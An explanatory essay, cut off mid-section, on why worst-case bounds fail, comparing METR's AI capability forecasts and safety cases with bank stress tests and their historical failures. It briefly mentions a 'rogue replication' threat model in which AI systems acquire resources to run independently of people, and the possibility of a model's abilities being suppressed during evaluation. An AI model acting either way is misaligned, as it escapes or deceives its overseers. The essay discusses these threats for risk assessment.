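# Why stated worst cases in AI risk assessments may fail to bound reality

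## What a stated worst case claims, and how it can be exceeded

A stated worst case is the most severe outcome that a risk assessment considers. Bank supervisors publish worst cases as hypothetical recessions. Companies that build advanced AI systems, and organisations that test them, publish worst cases as upper estimates of what a system can do, or as arguments that harm will stay below some level. In November 2025, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gave a "worst-case" estimate that OpenAI's models in April 2026 would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR chose the number so that 97.5% of its projections fell below it, and made the estimate conditional on no sudden break in the trend of AI progress.

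Suppose an OpenAI model had completed 15-hour tasks that April. METR might have made a mistake, or this might have been the one case in 40 that its own percentage allowed for. The trend might also have broken, in which case the estimate no longer applied. Someone who had relied on the number couldn't tell from it alone which of these had happened. The answer depends on what METR was claiming when it stated the worst case.

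The AI systems at issue are frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the group changes as the technology advances. A limit argued for last year's frontier models therefore needs new analysis before it can be applied to this year's.

### Three forms of worst case

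A severe scenario describes a course of bad events, usually without a probability. Bank supervisors use severe scenarios in stress tests, which calculate how much a bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A bank with $100 of loans and $90 of debts to depositors has $10 of capital. It would survive a $7 loss on its loans with $3 of capital left, but an $11 loss would leave it unable to repay everyone.

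The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes a recession in which US unemployment rises from 4.5% to a peak of 10% and house prices fall by 30%. The Federal Reserve says several times that these figures are not forecasts. It never put a probability on 10%, so unemployment of 11% would not show that it had made an error. The test does produce a claim that could be false, which is that a particular bank's capital would outlast a recession of this kind. A milder recession that used up that bank's capital would refute the claim, provided the bank still held roughly the assets that the supervisor had tested. Critics can also call the scenario too mild, but that is a dispute about judgement, and no single event decides it.

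A forecaster who states a percentile runs more risk of being wrong. The forecaster works out a distribution, which assigns probabilities across the range of possible outcomes, and states a value that a given share of the distribution lies below. That value is a bound, and an outcome beyond it is a breach. METR's estimate is of the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete half the time. The horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI runs, and AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

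Two percentiles together make a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited a January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th around 40, which makes a 60% prediction interval. A forecaster who gives such intervals expects to miss four times in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that the intervals are badly calibrated. They should be judged by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them over many forecasts. If 60% intervals contain the outcome only 30% of the time, they are too narrow, and if they contain it 95% of the time, they are too wide.

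An argued limit is a chain of reasoning from evidence and assumptions to the conclusion that harm will stay below some level. AI assessors specify the harm with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause it with an AI system, by what steps, and with what capabilities. METR used two threat models in its 2025 assessment. In one, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. In the other, "rogue replication", AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people. METR argued that even a time horizon of 20 hours, which it took as a more cautious limit than 13 hours and 25 minutes, would fall short of what either threat required. The argument relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities. METR assumed these assurances were true and did not verify them independently.

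A safety case is the fullest kind of argued limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition from safety engineering: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise ties a safety case to a given way of deploying the system. So if a company gives the same model new tools or wider permissions, the old safety case no longer covers it.

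Harm above an argued limit would refute it if every assumption behind the limit held. People may also discover that an assumption is false before any harm occurs. Safety engineers call a reason that would undercut a safety case a "defeater", and they try to list defeaters in advance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists several, including the possibility that an AI uses strategies with no human analogue, so that a comparison with human ability understates the risk. How much a defeater matters depends on what else supports the safety case. Many of those on the list would invalidate a case that relied only on the AI's inability to do harm, but would weaken a case less if it also relied on safeguards to prevent harm.

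The conclusion can also be right even when a closely related judgement looks doubtful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An absence of harm is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

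Real documents mix these forms. METR's figure of 13 hours and 25 minutes is a percentile, while its claim that 20 hours would be tolerable is an argued limit, and either can fail while the other holds. A model's time horizon could exceed 13 hours and 25 minutes without the model causing harm, or a horizon of eight hours could be enough for serious harm.

### Five ways past a worst case

The most obvious way is that the right variable moves further than anyone assumed. Unemployment goes to 13% when the scenario stopped at 10%. By March 2026 Cotra thought the January forecast was heading this way, and guessed that the time horizon at the end of the year would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The 80th percentile had been 40. (An outcome above an 80th percentile should still turn up one time in five when the forecaster has done nothing wrong.)

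Assessors can also leave out a variable, or a direction in which a variable could move. The Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario includes several interest rates, but it has the rates on safe government debt falling. A bank that would lose heavily if those rates rose could pass the test easily.

Some of these omissions happen because nobody has thought of the event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. They contrast frontier AI with medicine, where regulators who worry that a new drug damages the liver already know what liver damage looks like and mostly need to find out how often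 the drug causes it. With frontier AI, the list of harms is itself incomplete, and an analyst cannot assign a probability to something that is not on the list. They propose that teams repeatedly write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters put probabilities and costs on them. This would shorten the list of unimagined events, though they do not expect it to remove the uncertainty.

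Assessors sometimes anticipate the right events but misjudge how much harm they will cause. To estimate bank losses at a 10% unemployment rate, a supervisor needs a model of how many borrowers will default and how much the bank will recover from them. If the model underestimates the losses, a bank can pass the test and still fail in the recession it was tested against. When the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its scenarios in February, it left banks' existing stress-related capital requirements in place until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the wait would allow it to correct any deficiencies in its models after public comment.

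AI assessments have the same weakness. METR inferred low risk from a 20-hour time horizon partly because AI agents had so far done worse in messy real settings than on tests. For example, agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. If that gap closed, the same time horizon would mean greater risk.

A stated worst case can be exceeded when a condition it depends on fails. METR's estimate was conditional on there being no exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs or unusually large increases in computing power. Had OpenAI made such a breakthrough in January 2026 and reached 30 hours by April, the bound would not have applied. That is fair to the forecaster but little use to a reader who had planned around 13 hours. Unless the forecaster specifies beforehand what would count as a break in the trend, anyone can also explain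 away a breach by declaring that the trend broke.

Finally, an outcome can exceed the limit without the measuring instrument detecting it. In May 2026 METR added a notice that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, so those tasks could not have shown clearly whether a model had passed the 20-hour limit. A month later METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, and reported that the tasks could not provide one. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour ceiling applies to the earlier set. With any instrument, a breach outside the measurable range can go unrecorded, and a careless reader may conclude that the limit held.

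### How often an honest bound fails

Suppose a forecaster does everything right. Outcomes will still breach a 97.5% bound 2.5% of the time, or once in 40. If the forecaster issues 20 bounds on independent outcomes, the chance that all of them hold is 0.975 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.975^20 ≈ 0.60

The chance that even a faultless forecaster has at least one breach is therefore 1 − 0.60, or about 40%, so a single breach does not prove incompetence.

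A careless forecaster might also claim 97.5% when their bounds hold only 90% of the time, so outcomes exceed those bounds four times as often as they should. The table gives the chance of various track records for each forecaster.

| Record | Bounds that hold 97.5% of the time | Bounds that hold 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No breach in 5 | 88% | 59% |
| No breach in 20 | 60% | 12% |
| Exactly one breach in 20 | 31% | 27% |
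| Three or more breaches in 20 | 1% | 32% |

One breach in 20 bounds hardly helps tell the two forecasters apart. A run of five without a breach doesn't help much either, because the careless forecaster will manage that more often than not. A run of 20 without a breach is better evidence, and three breaches in 20 is better still. Statisticians have formal tests for deciding when a count of breaches is too high. A breach on the very first bound is four times as likely to happen to the careless forecaster, which is a good reason to examine how the bound was made, but it happens to careful forecasters too.

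Records of this length take a long time to build for frontier AI. METR's bound covered about the next six months. A forecaster who issues two such bounds a year needs two and a half years to collect five, and should expect one breach in 20 years if the bounds are well calibrated.

The arithmetic also assumes that the outcomes are independent, and for AI models they usually are not. METR notes that the uncertainties in its measurements of different models are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the selection of tasks. Twenty bounds that rest on the same tasks and the same trend line may therefore give little more assurance than one. In the extreme case, where either all 20 bounds hold or all 20 fail, the chance of any breach drops from 40% to 2.5%, but a breach would mean that all 20 had failed.

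Then there is the condition. METR's 97.5% describes the spread of projections inside its statistical model, and it said plainly that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a break had a 10% chance of happening and would carry the outcome past the bound half the time. The overall chance of ending up above the bound would then be

0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07

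or about one in 14 instead of one in 40. Most of that comes from the break in the trend, which the percentile leaves out.

A count of breaches also doesn't measure their size. A time horizon of 13 hours and 26 minutes and one of 100 hours would each have counted as one breach of METR's estimate, and readers can't tell from a percentile which to expect.

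## How bank supervisors build a severe scenario

Bank supervisors do not assign probabilities to their severe scenarios, but they still need a basis for choosing the numbers. In the United States, those numbers help determine how much capital each large bank must have.

US officials improvised the first bank stress test in 2009 to reverse a loss of confidence in the country's banks. Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), was at the Treasury Department at the time and recalls the effort in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Congress then made the test a legal requirement, and since 2020 the Fed has used the results to calculate a separate capital requirement for each bank.

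### The Fed's recession, step by step

The Fed starts from the current state of the economy. For the 2026 test, that was the last quarter of 2025, when unemployment was 4.5% and share prices had risen 16% in a year. Its staff then write quarterly paths to early 2029 for 28 variables, 16 for the United States and 12 for other economies. For comparison, they also write a baseline close to the average of private forecasts.

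The Fed sets the path of the unemployment rate first, because other measures of economic activity tend to move with it in a recession. Its scenario design policy, which dates from 2013, calls for a rise of 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or more if the peak would otherwise be below 10%. In the 2026 scenario, a 5-point rise would have reached only 9.5%, so unemployment rises by 5.5 points to 10%, peaking in the third quarter of 2027.

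The house-price rule is based on the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person. The 2019 version of the policy calls for that ratio to fall by at least 25%, or by enough to return it to its low after the 2007–09 financial crisis, whichever is larger. The fall is therefore bigger when housing is more expensive relative to income. The ratio was lower than a year earlier, so the Fed set the 2026 fall at about 30%, slightly smaller than the previous one.

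For several other variables, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets a range and picks a value within it. In 2026 it aimed for values near the upper third of most ranges. For example, the range for the fall in commercial property prices was 30% to 45%, and the Fed chose 39%.

A small economic model fills in most of the rest. It calculates economic output from unemployment using Okun's law, a long-observed relationship between the two. It then calculates inflation using the Phillips curve, in which high unemployment lowers inflation. Finally, it sets short-term interest rates with a Taylor rule, a formula for how a central bank responds to inflation and weak output.

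| Variable | Late 2025 | Worst point in the 2026 scenario | What determined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% | The 10% floor |
| House prices | | down 30% | Ratio of prices to income |
| Commercial property prices | | down 39% | Choice within a range |
| Share prices | | down 58% | A guide that makes falls larger after large rises |
| Economic output (real GDP) | | down 4.6% | Model, from unemployment |
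| Inflation | 2.8% | 1% | Model |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 3.7% | 0.1% | Model |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 4.1% | 2.3% | A guide, checked against past recessions |

The order of these steps limits the kinds of recession they can produce. Once unemployment rises, the Phillips curve lowers inflation, and the Taylor rule then lowers interest rates. The steps cannot produce a recession in which an oil shortage raises prices and unemployment together. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) treats this as a central weakness. In such a recession the Fed might keep rates high, so that borrowers defaulted while the bank's bonds lost value and its depositors left for better returns. The Fed acknowledges that falling long-term rates help some banks and hurt others, but under these rules a bank that benefits can expect to benefit again next year.

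Much of the remaining detail comes from a single crisis, that of 2007–09. Output in the euro area, Britain and Japan falls about 7.5% below the baseline by the end of 2026, because that is roughly how far it fell short of forecasts in early 2009. The drop in long-term US interest rates is also close to that of 2007–09. Such a scenario is clearly possible, since something very like it has happened, but supervisors can learn little from it about how a bank would cope with a different kind of crisis.

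Finally, the Fed adds shocks for banks that trade heavily, because a portfolio of bonds and derivatives can lose value in days, while loans go bad over months. In the 2026 test, it applied a "global market shock", a set of sudden price changes, to the trading positions of eight banks. Those eight and two others each had to absorb the default of its largest counterparty, the firm that owes it the most on its trades.

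### From the recession to a capital requirement

The Fed then needs models of what this recession would do to each bank. For a loan, the basic sum is

expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of mortgages, and a model predicts that in the scenario 5% of them will default and the bank will lose 35% of each defaulted loan. The predicted loss is $1.75 billion. If the recession unfolded exactly as written but 8% of the mortgages defaulted, the loss would be $2.8 billion, over $1 billion more than predicted. The Fed makes estimates like this across a bank's loans, adds trading and operational losses, and subtracts the total from the revenue it expects the bank to earn over the same period.

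It expresses what is left as the ratio of common equity, essentially shareholders' money, to the bank's risk-weighted assets. US government bonds have a weight of 0%, most mortgages 50% and most corporate loans 100%. A bank with $100 billion of each has $150 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it has $18 billion of common equity, its ratio is 12%.

In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks it tested would lose nearly $708 billion in the scenario. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recover to 12.7%, and every bank would stay above the regulatory minimum. The ratio falls by only 1.6 points because the banks keep earning money in the scenario. In the 2024 test it fell by 2.8 points. According to the Levy Economics Institute, the fall is smaller now because the Fed projects higher revenues, helped by higher long-term interest rates, and not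 because it projects lower losses. If that is right, the banks look safer mainly because the Fed forecasts that they would earn more in a deep recession.

Each bank's requirement, the stress capital buffer, follows from its own result:

buffer = largest fall in the ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher

A bank whose ratio fell by 1.6 points and whose dividends came to 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets would have a total of 2.2%, so it would get the 2.5% minimum. Its ratio could fall by another 0.3 points in the scenario without raising its requirement.

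These calculations also leave out how large banks weaken each other when several are in trouble at once. Barr (2025) argues in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the Fed should choose cautious assumptions elsewhere to compensate.

### Why the scenario gets harsher in good times

If the Fed's scenario always added 5 percentage points to the current unemployment rate, then in a boom, with unemployment at 3.5%, the scenario would peak at 8.5%. Banks would pass easily and could pay out more to their shareholders, perhaps just as they were making their worst loans. In a slump, with unemployment at 9%, the scenario would peak at 14%, and banks would have to raise capital or cut lending when doing so would hurt the economy most. Economists call a rule like this procyclical, because it amplifies both the boom and the slump.

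The 10% floor on unemployment works against this, because unemployment has to rise by 6.5 points from 3.5% but only 3 points from 8%. The guides for house prices and shares have a similar effect. Shares had gained about 41% in the two years before the 2026 test, and the Fed's scenario had them fall further than the 2025 scenario did.

A harsher scenario doesn't mean that the Fed thinks a recession has become more likely, and a milder one shouldn't be taken as reassurance. The adjustment also responds only to the variables in the rules, so if banks take on more risk without affecting unemployment, house prices or share prices, the scenario doesn't change.

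### Britain and the European Union

The Bank of England also aims for harsher scenarios when risks have built up, but it has been more willing than the Fed to change the type of recession. Its 2025 test began with a shock to global supply. In the scenario, inflation rose, the Bank's interest rate went up to 8%, and British unemployment reached 8.5%. The Fed's model can't produce this combination of high unemployment and high interest rates.

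In the European Union's test, which the European Banking Authority runs every two years, banks calculate their own losses. They use their own models within a common set of rules, and supervisors challenge the results. The test has no pass mark, but supervisors consider the results when they tell each bank how much capital it should hold. Banks have an interest in flattering results, so the rules are tight. However, a mistake in one bank's model affects only that bank, rather than all 32 as a mistake in a Fed model can.

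Supervisors also run exploratory scenarios that set no capital requirement. The Bank of England used one in 2021 to look at climate risks over 30 years. In 2023 and 2024 it used another to study how banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds would react to a sudden market shock, and how each one's reaction would hurt the others. The Fed's exploratory analysis in 2024 included a severe recession with persistent inflation and rising interest rates. With no capital requirement depending on the result, supervisors can try a strange scenario without first defending it as a fair basis for regulation, and banks have less reason to fight it. The drawback is that a bank that does badly faces no automatic consequence.

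### Measuring how plausible a scenario is

"Severe but plausible" is the usual standard for these scenarios, and supervisors mostly judge plausibility by eye. Statisticians can measure one version of it with the Mahalanobis distance, which asks how unusual a combination of movements is given how the variables normally move together. In general form,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of values in the scenario and μ is the list of the variables' averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. A larger D² means a less plausible scenario.

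With two variables the formula is easier to read. Measure each shock in standard deviations, the usual unit for the size of a typical movement, and call the shocks a and b. If r is the correlation between the two variables, then

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Let a be the change in unemployment and b the change in interest rates, and suppose that their correlation is −0.6, so rates usually fall when unemployment rises. A recession like the Fed's might have unemployment up by 2 standard deviations and rates down by 2:

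D² = (4 − 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 5

Now let both rise by 2:

D² = (4 + 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 20

Each variable moves as far in the second scenario as in the first, but the second combination goes against the usual pattern. If the variables follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of a joint shock at least as far out, in any direction, is e^(−D²/2). That is about 8% for the first scenario and 1 in 22,000 for the second. A supervisor who trusted these figures would have good reason to ignore the second scenario.

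But the figures depend on the correlation between unemployment and interest rates, which is estimated from past data. The estimate is negative if the data come from a long period of low inflation, when central banks cut rates whenever unemployment rises. In the 1970s and early 1980s, however, high unemployment and high interest rates often occurred together.

| Correlation | Unemployment +2, rates −2 | Unemployment +2, rates +2 |
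|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| +0.3 | 11.4 | 6.2 |

At a correlation of +0.3, the scenario that seemed a 1-in-22,000 event becomes a 1-in-22 event and is the more plausible of the two. Data from calm periods also make the standard deviations too small. If both variables turn out to be twice as volatile as estimated, every D² in the table drops to a quarter of its value. Real financial shocks are also extreme more often than a normal distribution implies, so even a correct D² can make a crisis look rarer than it is.

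### Searching for the worst case

Once there is a measure of plausibility, nobody has to choose the scenario by hand. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, proposed fixing a maximum distance and then searching every scenario within it for the one in which a given portfolio loses most:

maximise loss(x), subject to D² ≤ k

Suppose a bank loses $3 billion for each standard deviation rise in unemployment and $4 billion for each standard deviation rise in interest rates. In the recession with falling rates (+2, −2), it loses $6 billion on unemployment and gains $8 billion on rates, for a net gain of $2 billion. That scenario has D² = 5. A search of all scenarios with a D² of 5 or less finds a loss of $7.3 billion, in which unemployment rises by only 0.4 standard deviations and rates rise by 1.5. A supervisor who had picked the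 recession would have concluded that the bank was in excellent shape, although a scenario at least as plausible would have cost it billions.

The search has the same weakness as the distance it uses, because its result depends on the estimated correlation. With a correlation of +0.3 instead of −0.6, the worst loss within the same limit is $12.7 billion, and it comes from a large rise in both variables. Anyone relying on $7.3 billion as a bound would have underestimated the worst loss by more than $5 billion because of an error in that one estimate.

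Breuer and colleagues also showed that the most plausible way to fill in variables a scenario doesn't mention is to give each its expected value given the shocks already chosen. With the original correlation of −0.6, if unemployment rises by 2 standard deviations, the most plausible move in rates is a fall of 1.2 standard deviations, which gives D² = 4. The Fed does something similar when it fixes unemployment and uses its model to calculate output, inflation and short-term rates. This is a good way to find the most plausible recession with 10% unemployment, but that may not be the recession that would hurt a particular bank.

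### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. British regulators have required banks to run them since 2010. In the mathematical version, the bank fixes the loss it could not survive and looks for the most plausible scenario that produces it:

minimise D², subject to loss(x) ≥ the loss that would break the bank

If a $10 billion loss would break the imaginary bank, its nearest route to failure is a rise of about 0.6 standard deviations in unemployment and 2.1 in interest rates, with D² = 9.4. So the danger to this bank is a rise in interest rates. Its managers could not have learned this from recessions in which rates fell, however many they studied. If the correlation were +0.3, D² would fall to 3.1 and failure would look much closer.

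In practice most reverse stress tests are less mathematical. Managers ask what would put the bank out of business, such as the loss of a major source of funding, a fraud, or several modest problems at once, and then how that might happen. This can reveal weaknesses unrelated to the variables in a supervisor's scenario. It also avoids the argument about whether 10% unemployment is severe enough, because the scenario is made as severe as it must be for the bank to fail.

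A bank can usually fail in many ways, however, and a search for the nearest one may miss another almost as near. A mathematical search can't find a failure that depends on a variable its model leaves out. The breaking point is also uncertain, because depositors may run from a bank while it still has capital. Managers can settle on a failure so outlandish that they can safely dismiss it. Since every bank ends up with a different scenario, supervisors can't easily use the results to compare banks or to set requirements by a common standard.

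### The dispute over publishing the test

For years the Fed released its scenario each February and only partly described its loss models. In December 2024 it announced that it would seek public comment on both, and banking groups sued it that month for more openness. It released detailed proposals in October 2025.

The case for publication is partly legal. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms and banks, argued in a joint letter with other groups that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they impose binding capital requirements. On this view, the public should be able to comment on them as it can on other regulations. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the Fed's Michelle Bowman complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal. Supporters also expect outsiders to find mistakes. The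 Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) adds that banks could see how much capital a new line of business would require and plan for it.

Barr objected that banks could also see which assets' risks the models underestimate, and buy more of those assets. They could make their balance sheets look safer before the test, or take out temporary hedges that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many banks favoured the same assets, an error in one model would become a risk to the whole system. Barr also expected a "one-way ratchet", since banks would object to changes that raised their requirements but not to those that lowered them. Annual consultation would also slow changes to the models, and a published model can't be made secret again.

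The timetable gave some basis for the worry that banks would tidy up their balance sheets before the test. The Fed published its proposed 2026 scenario in October 2025 and tested the banks on their balance sheets as of 31 December, so they had about two months' notice. Banks get no such notice when a scenario is published in February for the previous December's balance sheet.

Barr calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, worth around $115 billion. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model relied partly on the banks' own estimates, which they would have a reason to inflate.

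Some critics objected to predictability itself. According to Banking Dive, Senator Elizabeth Warren said of a related plan to average results over two years that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." By contrast, Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, welcomed public scrutiny and suggested that the assumptions in the proposed 2026 scenario were implausible, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

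The first round of comments changed little. In February 2026 the Fed kept the recession essentially as proposed and reduced parts of the market shock, including the fall in the value of certain mortgage-backed securities. Barr had predicted changes in this direction, but two small adjustments in one year are weak evidence that the scenarios will keep getting milder. Barr voted against the final scenarios, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) to changes to the models that had made the test milder. Barr also opposed the decision to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, calling it an example of the stagnation that public comment would cause.

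*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, with Barr voting against. The Fed will now invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and that the one causing the larger loss will count. It also reports that from 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results when it sets the buffer. The Fed expects this package to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

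Nobody yet knows how much banks will adapt to the published models. Barr says the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate the effect. One way to find out would be to check whether banks expand fastest in the assets where their own loss estimates exceed the Fed's. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, recommends no longer using the test to set capital, which would avoid the problem. He would keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, making it more like an exploratory scenario.

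But averaging two years of results can delay part of the increase in a bank's buffer. Suppose a bank's projected fall in capital is 1.6 points one year and 2.8 the next, because the test has begun to pick up a risk it used to miss. The Fed would base the buffer on the average, 2.2. If the result stayed at 2.8, the full increase would arrive a year late.

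## When events went beyond the banks' scenarios

Several financial companies have passed a stress test and then failed within months. In 2020, by contrast, the large American banks survived a shock well beyond the one in their supervisor's scenario.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders or guarantee them for investors. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stress, with falling house prices and large moves in interest rates. That year the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded, in a paper that Fannie Mae published, that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported enough capital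 in all 24 quarters that the rule applied, usually by a wide margin. In September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt the part of OFHEO's model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business. One problem was that OFHEO had copied its house-price path from a group of southern states between 1984 and 1993, where prices fell 11% from peak to trough. After 2006 they fell by almost 18% nationally. The decline in OFHEO's scenario also started too late, after prices had risen by 2% over the first ten quarters. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so the scenario put little stress on new mortgages when they were most at risk.

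The loss model was a separate problem. Frame and colleagues isolated it by giving the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of the mortgages would default over two years, when the true figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. People who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60% in data from before 2000, and 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008.

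The table shows when each version of the test would first have projected losses above 0.45% of the mortgages, the legal minimum for capital against this risk.

| Loss model | House prices in the scenario | Losses first above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | OFHEO's | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| OFHEO's original | Actual path after 2006 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
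| Re-estimated, with more variables | Actual path after 2006 | Second half of 2006 |

The original test gave its warning in the same quarter that the companies failed. Correcting either the model or the scenario would have moved the warning three quarters earlier. Correcting both, and adding data on local unemployment and borrowers' credit scores, would have moved it about two years earlier. The results in the bottom two rows depend on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew what house prices would do, but the result in the second row requires only data that OFHEO could have had at the time.

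Even the best version of the test covered only mortgages already on the books, so it missed losses on later loans. More than half of the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Leaving out new loans was deliberate. Congress's auditors had advised in 2002 that any assumption about future lending would be speculative.

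So the worst case failed in several ways at once. House prices fell further than in the scenario, the model underestimated the harm, and each new mortgage the companies bought broke the assumption that their loan book would not change. Fannie Mae's accounts were also unreliable. After OFHEO made the company correct them, they showed that its capital had been below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003.

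OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to run it, so a material change meant new public rulemaking. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. This history supports Barr's fear that publishing the Fed's models will make them hard to change. But it is only one case, and OFHEO was a much weaker regulator than the Fed that could not even sue on its own behalf.

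In July 2008, Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which can set capital requirements and wind up a failed company. The new agency took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac within weeks and suspended the old requirements.

### Irish banks and Dexia

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published stress test results for 91 banks. The scenario was a second recession soon after that of 2008–09 and a fall in the value of government bonds. To pass, a bank needed a tier 1 capital ratio of at least 6%. Tier 1 is a broader measure of capital than common equity. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), only seven banks would fall below 6%, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion.

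Both Irish banks in the test passed. Bank of Ireland had €933 million more than it needed and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) had €352 million more, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. But The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reports that AIB's pass depended on €7.4 billion of capital that the Irish regulator had already demanded and the bank had not yet raised. By late November, both banks were waiting for a bailout from the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). The following March, Ireland's central bank ran a harsher test and told AIB to find another €13.3 billion.

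The scenario underestimated the Irish government's borrowing costs. It had the interest rate on ten-year bonds reaching 6.7% by the end of 2010, but the actual rate reached about 9%. This happened even though the economy did better than in the scenario, which had Irish output falling by 2.1% that year. Ireland had guaranteed its banks' debts, so losses at the banks made the state look less able to pay, and doubts about the state drove away the banks' depositors and lenders. Anglo Irish Bank, which cost the state more than any other bank, was not among the 91 banks tested.

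CEBS had included government bonds, but in a way that missed most of the risk. Banks hold bonds they mean to sell in a "trading book", valued at market prices, and bonds they mean to keep in a "banking book", where a fall in price need not count as a loss. The 2010 test cut the value of Greek bonds by 23.1%, Irish bonds by 12.8% and German bonds by 4.7%, but only in the trading book. Bonds in the banking book caused no losses because CEBS excluded the possibility that a government might default. A bank with €1 billion of Greek bonds in its trading book and €9 billion in its banking book would therefore have lost €231 million on them. If the cut had applied to all €10 billion, the bank would have lost €2.3 billion.

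The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011, partly closed this gap. EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) describes how banks had to set money aside for government bonds in the banking book, based on the bonds' credit ratings. For the lowest rating short of default, the sum was

36.15% chance of default × 40% lost in a default ≈ 14.5%

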